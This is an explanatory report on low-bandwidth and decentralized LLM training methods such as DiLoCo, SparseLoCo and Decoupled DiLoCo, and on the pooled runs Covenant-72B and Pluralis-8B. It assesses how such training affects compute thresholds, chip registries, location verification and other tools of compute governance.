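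The averaging in step 4 includes momentum, which carries part of each earlier round's change into the next, so that changes in the same direction build up and random ones cancel out. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 512 million weights and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. Without momentum, DiLoCo reached only 2.87, more than twice as far from ordinary training.

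DiLoCo produces a somewhat worse model than ordinary training because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Each learns from different text, and averaging them doesn't give the model that one continuous run would have produced. More participants make this worse. With 50 steps between exchanges, Sarfi and colleagues measured a loss of 2.81 for DiLoCo with 8 participants, 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. Epoch AI estimates that eight participants need 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training to produce an equally good model. DiLoCo works worst with thousands of participants, which is what most people imagine when they hear of training over the internet. Extending the trend to 10,000 participants suggests that they would need six times as much computation as a data centre, but nobody has tried anything close to that number, so the figure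 could be well off.

To reduce the waiting that remains, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* combines DiLoCo with "gossip", in which each machine swaps updates with a few others instead of with everyone at once. On models of up to a billion weights, this kept machines busier than DiLoCo did and handled failures better, while the models learned about as well or slightly less well.

### Sending less each time

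A pseudo-gradient is still as long as the model. SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues developed at Covenant AI and several universities, shortens it by sending only the largest changes and keeping a record of the rest. For each participant r, a round consists of four updates:

- Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ
- sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β·eᵣ + Δᵣ))
- new eᵣ = β·eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ
- new θ = θ − α·(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) / R

Here θ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, θᵣ for participant r's weights after H steps of local training, and Δᵣ for the difference between them, called the pseudo-gradient. The record eᵣ starts at zero and holds the changes that participant r has calculated but not yet sent. The factor β, slightly below one, makes old entries fade. Top-k divides the list into blocks, keeps the k values with the largest magnitude in each, and sets the others to zero. Q rounds the remaining values to a few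 levels. The result, sᵣ, is the message participant r sends. R is the number of participants whose messages count, and α sets how much of the average of those messages goes into the shared weights.

The third line is called error feedback. Suppose that β is 0.95, a weight needs a change of 0.1 every round, and the participant sends only values above 0.25. In the first round, the participant records 0.1 and sends nothing. In the second, the record reaches 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.195, still too small to send. In the third, it reaches 0.285, and the participant sends it. Error feedback therefore delays a small but persistent change instead of discarding it.

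Sarfi and colleagues found that the record also does most of what momentum does, since it too accumulates changes over many rounds. That may explain why, surprisingly, sending less made the models better, up to a point. With eight participants and 15 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 while sending about 3 percent of the values. This was nearly as good as ordinary training and better than DiLoCo, which sent all the values. Each participant sent about 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run, while ordinary training would have needed about 2,500. Choosing values at random instead of by size raised the loss to 2.98. Sending only 0.05 percent of the values also made the model worse.

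Covenant-72B is the largest model trained in this way. SparseLoCo divides the model's 72.7 billion weights into blocks of 4,096, and each participant sends 64 values from each block. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify its position among the 4,096. That makes 896 bits per block, or about 0.22 bits per weight, compared with 32 bits per weight for a full gradient. A message for the whole model is therefore about 2 gigabytes instead of 291, or 146 times smaller. Participants also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps, so the total traffic was nearly 4,400 times less than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

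The reported speed of these exchanges is harder to accept. According to Lidin and colleagues, each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, on links that carried no more than 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. But uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds, and downloading the messages of 19 other participants at 500 takes ten minutes. Either the links were faster than reported or the 70 seconds leaves out part of the transfer. The method works in either case. Even if a participant's GPUs sat idle during all of these transfers, it would have spent about 60 percent of its time training, instead of the 94.5 percent that Lidin and colleagues report.

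### Splitting a model's layers among machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both require each participant to hold the entire model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, including the gradient and the optimizer's running averages, so a model of 8.6 billion weights needs nearly 140 gigabytes, more than any gaming card has. Covenant AI expected every participant to provide at least eight B200 data-centre chips, while Pluralis Research split up the model so that each participant held only part of it.

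A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In pipeline parallelism, different machines hold different layers, and each machine passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. After the last layer, corrections travel back along the same route. Pluralis-8B's layers were divided into seven stages, which reduced the memory needed to about 20 gigabytes per stage, excluding activations. That much fits on a good gaming graphics card.

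A machine in a pipeline has to send and receive hundreds of megabits for every small batch, whereas a DiLoCo participant can work alone for half an hour. Pluralis's method restricts the activations to a small part of the range of values they could take, so the machines can send them using about a hundredth of the data. Large models also have an advantage, because the activations grow in proportion to the model's width while the calculation in each layer grows with the square of the width, so each machine computes for longer per megabit it sends.

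Many machines held copies of the same stage. To keep the copies in agreement, the machines averaged a small fraction of their weights at a time, in the background, while training continued. Separate programs that needed no GPU sent each batch through one machine per stage, gave more work to faster machines and avoided broken ones. Avraham and colleagues tested how well this system tolerated slow and failing machines, using models of about a billion weights. Training still worked when some machines were ten times faster than others. It got worse when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered once the failing ones were removed from the network.

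The two approaches can be combined. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) apply SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a divided model. A group of people with modest hardware could then act as one participant alongside others who own whole servers.

### The pooled runs

The table compares the four main runs in which several owners supplied hardware to train a model from scratch. The total FLOP figures use the usual estimate for models of this kind, six operations per weight per training token.

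| Model | Weights | Training text | Total FLOP | Who could join | Main way of saving bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants | DiLoCo, 8-bit numbers |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants | Compression at every step |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware | SparseLoCo |
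| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²² | Anyone with the hardware | Split layers, compressed activations |

Prime Intellect first reproduced DiLoCo as free software and trained a model across two continents and three countries, with the machines busy 90 to 95 percent of the time. In 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers with eight H100 chips each. Each server trained on its own for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent a little over 8 minutes synchronizing with the others. The servers were idle for nearly a fifth of the run, even though they sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32.

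Nous Research, another startup, built Consilience 40B using a method called DeMo. Participants communicated after every step, instead of training alone for long periods as in DiLoCo, but sent only a compressed selection of the changes. Part of SparseLoCo's compression method comes from DeMo. In Sarfi and colleagues' small tests, DeMo produced clearly worse models than either DiLoCo or SparseLoCo.

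Several different counts of Covenant-72B's participants are correct because they measure different things. The rules allowed at most 20 contributions per round, and the average was 16.9. An average of 24.4 participants were submitting work at any time, because the organizers wanted reserves to replace dropouts and a validator rejected weak or suspicious submissions. At least 70 different identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an identity on the Bittensor blockchain can change hands, but some owners may have held more than one. The often-quoted figure of 160 chips is 20 participants times eight chips each. Some participants brought more than eight, so the true number may have been higher at times.

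In its main test, the validator ran the model on a little data before and after applying a participant's change and checked whether the loss fell. It also compared the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. A participant whose change helped more on the other data had probably copied someone else's work, and got a negative score. The system also scaled each accepted change against the median size, so that nobody could take over the model by submitting a very large one.

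Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of decentralized training. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributed machines over 40 days, most of them with consumer GPUs, plus a small number that Pluralis ran itself. The contributed machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, or about twice each on average. The 330 can't be compared directly with Covenant's 70, because the first figure counts machines and the second counts participants, each of whom had a server worth many gaming PCs. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, 63 percent of what a group of H100s in a data centre achieved with the same theoretical computing power. Pluralis therefore needed about 1.6 times as much theoretical computing power to do the same work, which is a modest penalty if the hardware would otherwise have sat idle.

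Universities have a harder time than either company because their firewalls block incoming connections. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, got around this by having each campus connect outwards to a cloud server that held the shared weights. They trained two small models across several campuses, the larger with a billion weights, and the training was stable. They still consider mixed hardware, unreliable links and incompatible networks unsolved problems at the scale that broad participation would require.

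### How good the pooled models are

Covenant AI's main evidence is a comparison with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of dozens of school and professional subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6. K2, a 65-billion-weight model that the LLM360 project trained in an ordinary cluster, scored 65.5. Covenant-72B was trained on little more than half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B. It scored lower than both models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

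The earlier pooled models did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 on MMLU, below the 41.7 of Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B. Consilience 40B scored 24.2, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing among four answers. Nous Research was still training the Consilience series when Lidin and colleagues tested a version from its first run, so the score is not for a finished model. Still, these results show that the number of weights is a poor guide to how well a model performs.

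The MMLU scores do not show that a model trained over the internet is as good as one trained in a data centre, because the training data also differed. Covenant AI used a newer collection of web text than Meta had in 2023, and finished with 14 billion tokens of selected material, over a quarter of it instructions. This final stage raised scores on the harder tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not fully controlled" and attribute the lower scores to data and training recipe. If they are right, the same differences may explain the higher scores. A controlled comparison would require training a 72-billion-weight model in a data centre on the same text, which Sarfi and colleagues say would be too expensive.

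Small tests suggest that ordinary training would have produced a better model than Covenant-72B. In tests with 16 participants and 50 steps between exchanges, sending 64 of every 4,096 values (1.56 percent), as Covenant's participants did, gave a loss of 2.92, compared with 2.87 for plain DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training (lower is better). Sending 12.5 percent gave 2.80. Covenant's participants exchanged changes every 30 steps, which should have helped, and a model 140 times larger than the one tested may behave differently. But Covenant AI seems to have given up some quality in return for small messages, and nobody knows how much.

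Avraham and colleagues compared the loss of Pluralis-8B with that of a centralized reference run and found that the two stayed close throughout. This is better evidence than Covenant's that a pooled run needn't produce a worse model, though Pluralis-8B is only about an eighth of the size of Covenant's model.

All these results come from the people who built the systems. Anyone can download Covenant-72B's weights and repeat the tests of its ability, so self-reporting is less of a concern than usual for those results. It is more of a concern for the time spent communicating, because outsiders can't repeat that measurement and the published figures are inconsistent.

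Even if the reported results are accurate, pooled models are far behind the best models. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but still "a long way from the frontier". It matches a model about two and a half years older, whereas the best open-weight models trail closed ones by months. It was first trained to process only 2,048 tokens at a time, about three pages, and later training extended this to 8,192.

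The main reason is the amount of hardware. Clark notes that frontier developers train on tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster behind Meta's Muse models as gigawatt-scale, while twenty servers of the kind Covenant's participants used draw about 0.3 megawatts. Better compression can't close a gap that large by itself. Someone would also have to supply many more chips, and whether anyone might is a matter of forecasting.

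### Runs across one company's own sites

A company with several data centres has a much easier problem because it owns and trusts the machines and can rent or lay better cables between them. Google DeepMind published its latest method for training across data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo, in April 2026. The method was designed more to stop failures at one site from delaying the others than to save bandwidth, which earlier versions had already done.

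In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the chips into groups called learners, each training its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments of the weights, merges them and sends the result back. Ordinary DiLoCo waits for every learner, but this syncer can go ahead with a single learner's work, and then uses any spare time to let others catch up. Learners that have processed more text since the last merge count for more. If a learner fails, the others continue, and it later rejoins with a fresh copy of the model.

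When the researchers mixed two generations of Google's chips and merged whatever arrived first, without the short wait, the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. With the wait, the scores returned to about their earlier level and the chips were never idle. A company can therefore use older chips in a new run and add spare ones for part of the day. In one test, quadrupling the number of learners for part of the run cut training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent using the usual method.

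The largest real test trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this needed links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which companies can get between data centres without building new networks, and that training was over 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The four-region run is weak evidence about home users, whose upload speeds are dozens of times lower. In benchmark experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, average scores were 64.1 percent with the new method and 64.4 percent with the conventional one. This comparison is much cleaner than any involving Covenant-72B, because the same team trained the same kind of model both ways.

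The most striking figures come from simulations. Douillard puts the bandwidth required for training across eight data centres at 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, one fails on average every 26 seconds, yet with Decoupled DiLoCo the chips still spend 88 percent of their time on useful work. Douillard's chart compares this with 27 percent for conventional training, but that figure is for a system that stops whenever a chip fails. A fairer comparison is with a system that can drop the failed chips and continue, which Google already has, and for which the figure is 58 percent. The actual experiments used thousands of chips, and the controlled comparisons in the paper stopped at 9 billion weights.

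NVIDIA trained a far larger model, Nemotron-4 340B, first in one data centre with 3,072 GPUs, for comparison, and then across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Its engineers kept most of the traffic inside each data centre and split the rest into pieces that could be sent while the GPUs were calculating. This method is closer to ordinary training than DiLoCo is, and it depends on good links between the sites.

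Core Automation's run in November 2026 covered a much greater distance, with sites about 9,000 miles apart. A signal in optical fibre travels that far in about 70 milliseconds. This would be a serious delay for machines that had to exchange data several times a second, but it hardly matters to sites that train alone for minutes between exchanges. They are limited instead by how much data the link can carry.

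These results matter sooner than the results on pooled training for anyone trying to monitor computing power, because the companies that can use them already own enough chips to train a frontier model. The methods let those companies spread a training run over more sites, older hardware and spare capacity.

### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing time. A machine needs only a copy of the model to do this, and it sends back text, which is far smaller than a gradient.

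New weights still have to travel the other way after each update. A model of 32 billion weights at two bytes each is 64 gigabytes, which takes each machine 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the wait by letting machines keep working with an old copy, often two to five updates behind. The training then has to allow for attempts that a slightly different model produced.

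Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, the largest pooled run of its kind that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025. Over 800 machines produced the attempts used to train QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The organizers discarded every group in which all the attempts scored the same, because the training relies on differences in score. The scattered machines therefore had to produce more attempts, and they used four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training.

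Ordinary laptops can do this work too. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries produced the attempts and a single B200 did the training. The model, with 8.3 billion weights, learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate on questions it had not trained on rose from 29 to 63 percent. The run tested only one skill, which a program can easily score, so it doesn't show that volunteers could improve a model's abilities in general.

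Still, reinforcement learning lets small groups get around their biggest disadvantage by starting from a model that someone else paid to train, as Prime Intellect did with QwQ-32B. A group that starts from one of today's best open-weight models begins only months behind the frontier instead of years. The scattered machines also look like machines that are only running a model, which is what most rented GPUs are used for. The training itself, however, took place on a few central machines, and Prime Intellect moved the entire job into a data centre for INTELLECT-3.

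## Calculations of whether compute monitoring still works

Compute monitoring usually starts by looking for very large sites, because until recently a developer needed one to train a frontier model. The experiments with DiLoCo and its successors weaken that assumption. Researchers have had to calculate by how much, because the answer depends on amounts that no experiment can measure, such as how much hardware volunteers might one day assemble. Most of the calculations are short enough to check by hand, and their results differ greatly depending on whether the hardware belongs to one company with many sites or to many owners with a few machines each.

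### One company with many sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the most detailed plan for a multi-site training run at the frontier. The plan spreads 10 gigawatts of power demand, which Epoch AI expected the largest training clusters to need by the end of the decade, across 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site would have a data centre beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect the data centres.

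The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, with a theoretical capacity of 2 × 10²² operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that the GPUs would turn 30 percent of this into useful work. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to 2 × 10²² × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶, about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about a hundredth of that.

The plan uses ordinary data parallelism, so the sites would have to combine their gradients after every step. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the exchange, which would add at most five days to the run. A signal crosses 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds, which leaves most of the quarter-second for sending the data. Because the imagined model has 72 trillion weights, neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic.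 Even so, the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

A monitor could easily detect the sites in this design. There would be 23 of them instead of one campus, but even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 GPUs. By comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was using 240 megawatts when Epoch AI drew up the plan. Epoch AI already tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits, and a government could do at least as much.

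Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were exaggerated, also say that a company would have to lay huge amounts of fibre between its sites, and that officials could easily track the construction. This part of their argument is much weaker now. Epoch AI's plan needs so much fibre because it uses no low-bandwidth methods. A hundredfold saving, like the one reported for Streaming DiLoCo, would cut the bandwidth it needs from 6 petabits per second to 60 terabits per second, less than a third of what MAREA carries. Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States already has vast amounts of unused fibre in the ground, so a company might not need to dig.

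Their main argument, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, doesn't depend on fibre. Each of those companies has to buy its chips, and a government that tracks the purchases doesn't need to know how many buildings the chips end up in. Later figures from Epoch AI support this argument. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so ownership was becoming more concentrated even as multi-site training became easier.

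Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at the end of 2025 at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The 29 percent outside the five companies was therefore about 4.6 million, more than six times the capacity of New Carlisle, the giant site that Amazon built for Anthropic. Much of it presumably belongs to other large companies, but a list of a dozen owners can't be assumed to include all the owners who matter.

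Owners also rent out their machines. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Officials with a list of owners would still have to ask them who their customers were. Some owners are also abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. American officials could list most of the world's large owners by themselves, but they would need help from other governments to list the rest.

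### Dividing a run among providers

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is more pessimistic in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Ball wrote it soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He already opposed compute thresholds for a reason unrelated to decentralization. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. Lawmakers can raise the threshold to spare them, but developers are also learning to build capable models with less compute, so some of those models fall below it. Ball's example is GPT-4, which he describes as having 1.8 trillion weights. Eighteen months after its launch, models with 8 billion weights matched it on important tests.

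Proposed identity checks exempt small customers, and generally define "small" by the amount of computing power. Decentralized training can avoid these checks by dividing a run among several providers. The run can look small to each provider, because none can tell from its own records that the customer's job is part of something larger. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers who want to avoid regulation may organize their hardware to escape registration and monitoring, and that regulators must account for this when they write their rules.

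Ball acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew whether a training run could span data centres belonging to different companies, or mix different kinds of chip. Covenant-72B has since been trained on servers from many owners, and Google has mixed two generations of its chips in one run. Both runs were far below the frontier, but they remove two of his doubts about decentralized training.

This argument is a bigger problem for enforcement than for the threshold itself. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above a threshold of 10²⁶ whether its developer uses one building or forty, and an honest developer will report the same total. Dividing the run only makes it harder for anyone else to calculate that total. Ball is mainly concerned that some actor other than OpenAI or its main rivals would hide its total. Such an actor would have to rent a great deal of hardware from the fairly small number of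 companies that Heim and Pilz describe. Whether those companies would notice depends on whether they compare records. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought that work on identity checks and on monitoring what customers run was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

The 2026 review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a still more sceptical position, held by a critic named Mueller. He regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and concludes that governing it would require total control over the world's networked computers, which is unrealistic at best. He would be right if ordinary computers could train frontier models, but at present they can't, and an authority doesn't need to know about every laptop to find out who has bought 100,000 specialized chips. The review also warns that frontier runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training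 continues to scale, which would strengthen Mueller's objection.

### How far pooled runs are below the thresholds

The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token allows about two for processing the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four for working out how the weight should change. For the two permissionless runs, this gives:

- Covenant-72B: 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP
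- Pluralis-8B: 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

The most common thresholds in laws and bills are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much computation to reach the lower threshold and 208 times as much to reach the higher one. Pluralis-8B would have needed about 390 and 3,900 times as much.

When developers use more computation, they normally increase both the size of the model and the amount of training text. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP in this way, Covenant AI would have needed to train a model of about 330 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have needed about a trillion weights and 16 trillion tokens.

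The table compares the two runs with some larger ones, both real and hypothetical. The figures for Folding@home and Bitcoin are Epoch AI's estimates of what networks of that size could do.

| Run | Total FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/390 | 1/3,900 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/21 | 1/208 |
| Network the size of Folding@home, 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 1/5 |
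| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times | 5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Almost 10²⁷ | 100 times | 10 times |
| Network worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ | 300 times | 30 times |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, 100 days | 5 × 10²⁸ | 5,000 times | 500 times |

The table lists numbers of operations, which are only an approximate measure of how capable a model is. Pooled runs get less out of each operation than data-centre runs do, so a pooled model that just reached a threshold would probably be weaker than a conventional one trained with the same number of operations.

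### Whether pooled training can catch up

In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues asked for an estimate of how much computing power a community could pool. Epoch AI attempted one that December. It put the largest pooled runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the frontier, but found that they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier runs had grown about five times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year, and the time to close it would be:

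years = log(gap) ÷ log(4)

A 1,000-fold gap in training compute between pooled runs and the largest runs takes five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Comparing Grok 4 with Consilience 40B gives a gap of about 1,700-fold. On any of these figures, pooled runs would catch up in 2031.

The result is sensitive to the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase means growth of 20 times a year if it took about four and a half years, but only 14 times a year if it took five. At 14 times a year, a 2,000-fold gap would take more than seven years to close. The early runs were also tiny, and it is much easier to scale up a tiny run 20-fold than a large one.

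Epoch AI doesn't expect limited bandwidth to stop the growth. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods of saving bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger, and therefore about 64 times the computation, while better scheduling of the exchanges would allow a further fourfold increase in computation. Together these would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over the lower threshold. These methods somewhat reduce model quality, and nobody has tested them all together at that scale.

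Finding enough hardware is harder. The world has 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and a good part of them may sit idle for long periods, but a pooled project can reach only a fraction of them. To estimate that fraction, Epoch AI looked at two networks that persuaded many hardware owners to join.

Folding@home used volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, which helps in the search for drugs. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days that would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. This probably overstates how much AI training the network could do. Kryś and colleagues warn that the raw count doesn't carry over directly, because training is a very different kind of work. If the machines trained a model at 30 percent of that speed, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. The peak also came during the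 Covid pandemic, when volunteers had an unusually good reason to help.

Bitcoin shows that thousands of strangers can assemble enough capital for frontier AI without a company in charge, provided they expect to make money. Epoch AI multiplied the network's size by the price one mining company reported for new equipment and got about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt data centre that could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison applies only to the money, because Bitcoin miners use chips made solely for mining. Covenant AI uses the Bittensor blockchain to try to offer a similar incentive, on a far smaller scale.

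From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size, and that the fast growth could last three to six years. These estimates are consistent only under the unstated assumption that the pool of available hardware keeps growing as fast as the frontier. At 20 times a year, 50-fold growth takes 16 months and 5,000-fold growth takes less than three years. To get three to six years, one has to use the growth rate relative to the frontier, which is four times a year. If the hardware pool grows more slowly than the frontier, pooled training will run out of hardware sooner.

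Epoch AI also expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet, since they can afford more efficient methods. Smaller companies would have to find all the hardware themselves. Epoch AI therefore doubts that training runs on pooled hardware will reach the frontier this decade.

Training runs in 2026 so far support that doubt. If runs had grown 20-fold a year since Consilience 40B, the largest would now use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest of the pooled runs described earlier, used less than a tenth of that, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for 2025. This is only one year of evidence, and a single large run could restore the trend.

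Frontier training compute has also grown, though by less than a factor of five. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train GPT-6 Astra. That is twice as much as Grok 4 and about 2,100 times as much as Covenant-72B. Putting 2,100 into the formula gives five and a half years again, but counted from late 2026, so the forecast date is about a year later than the one calculated a year earlier.

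A pooled run could matter to a regulator long before it matched the largest training runs. Even in the generous version of the Folding@home comparison, it would use only a fiftieth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but that is above the 10²⁵ threshold, and there would be no large site to find. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcing a regulation relies on training happening in large data centres, pooled projects limit which models it can affect.

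### Registries, location checks and other responses

Most proposals for tracking computing power come from efforts to enforce US export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates three things an official may want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. A training run scattered across many sites may use only chips that are where they should be and held by legitimate owners. To recognize such a run, officials need to know what the chips are being used for, which is the hardest of the three to verify.

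A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and update the record whenever one changed hands. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) has proposed a similar measure, which would require notifying the US government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. A registry is well suited to monitoring multi-site training because it counts all the chips a company owns, however many buildings they are in. It would also have covered much of the hardware used to train Covenant-72B, which consisted of data-centre chips, but it would have missed most of Pluralis-8B's because nobody proposes to register gaming cards.

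Location verification checks whether a chip is at its recorded location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company hadn't gone to China. GPS wouldn't work as well because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

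Chip tracking seems feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman sponsoring a bill to require it. Foster recalls that Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose tracking, so if Foster remembers it accurately, the company's private admission is stronger evidence than the association's public doubts.

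CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It concludes that the US government could introduce location verification at a significant but feasible cost, and that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it finds serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and recommends following up the leads with physical inspections.

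Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the $3 million per rack that Epoch AI assumes in its 10-gigawatt plan, $3 billion would buy about 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs. Under the plan's other assumptions, these GPUs could perform about 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, as many as it took to train GPT-6 Astra. The real shipments were probably a mixture of chips at inflated prices, spread among many buyers. Even so, smuggling on this scale would make chip purchases a less complete record than Heim and Pilz's argument assumes.

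Location checks help less with scattered training. The bill that Foster supports covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it wouldn't apply to a run spread across American sites. A chip verified to be in Ohio may be serving a chatbot, training a small model or helping to train a very large one. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the checks with a central registry, which would show who owns a chip but not what it is being used for.

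Sharing information between providers addresses divided runs more directly. If providers compared the usage records they already keep, as Heim and Pilz suggest, they could notice a customer whose modest purchases added up to a large one. Kryś and colleagues think traffic between the providers might also reveal a divided run, though they think it could be disguised. Information sharing covers only the providers that take part. It would work well for a few large cloud companies and poorly for small operators or people lending a machine from home.

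Rahman also recommends whistleblowing as a countermeasure. A frontier run involves many engineers, any of whom might report a plan to hide part of it, but nobody has calculated how likely they are to do so. Whistleblowers are hardly needed to detect permissionless runs, because these have to recruit strangers. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis run public platforms for this purpose. An official could learn of such a run from its website without being able to find most of the machines. A secret project could not recruit volunteers from the public, which is the most plausible way of getting enough hardware.

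Inspections can establish what the other methods only suggest, but each one takes time. A government could visit 23 data centres but couldn't realistically search the homes of several hundred people with gaming computers. Inspections also work better as a surprise, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's audits are "periodic" and only one of several options.

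### Computation that is no longer needed

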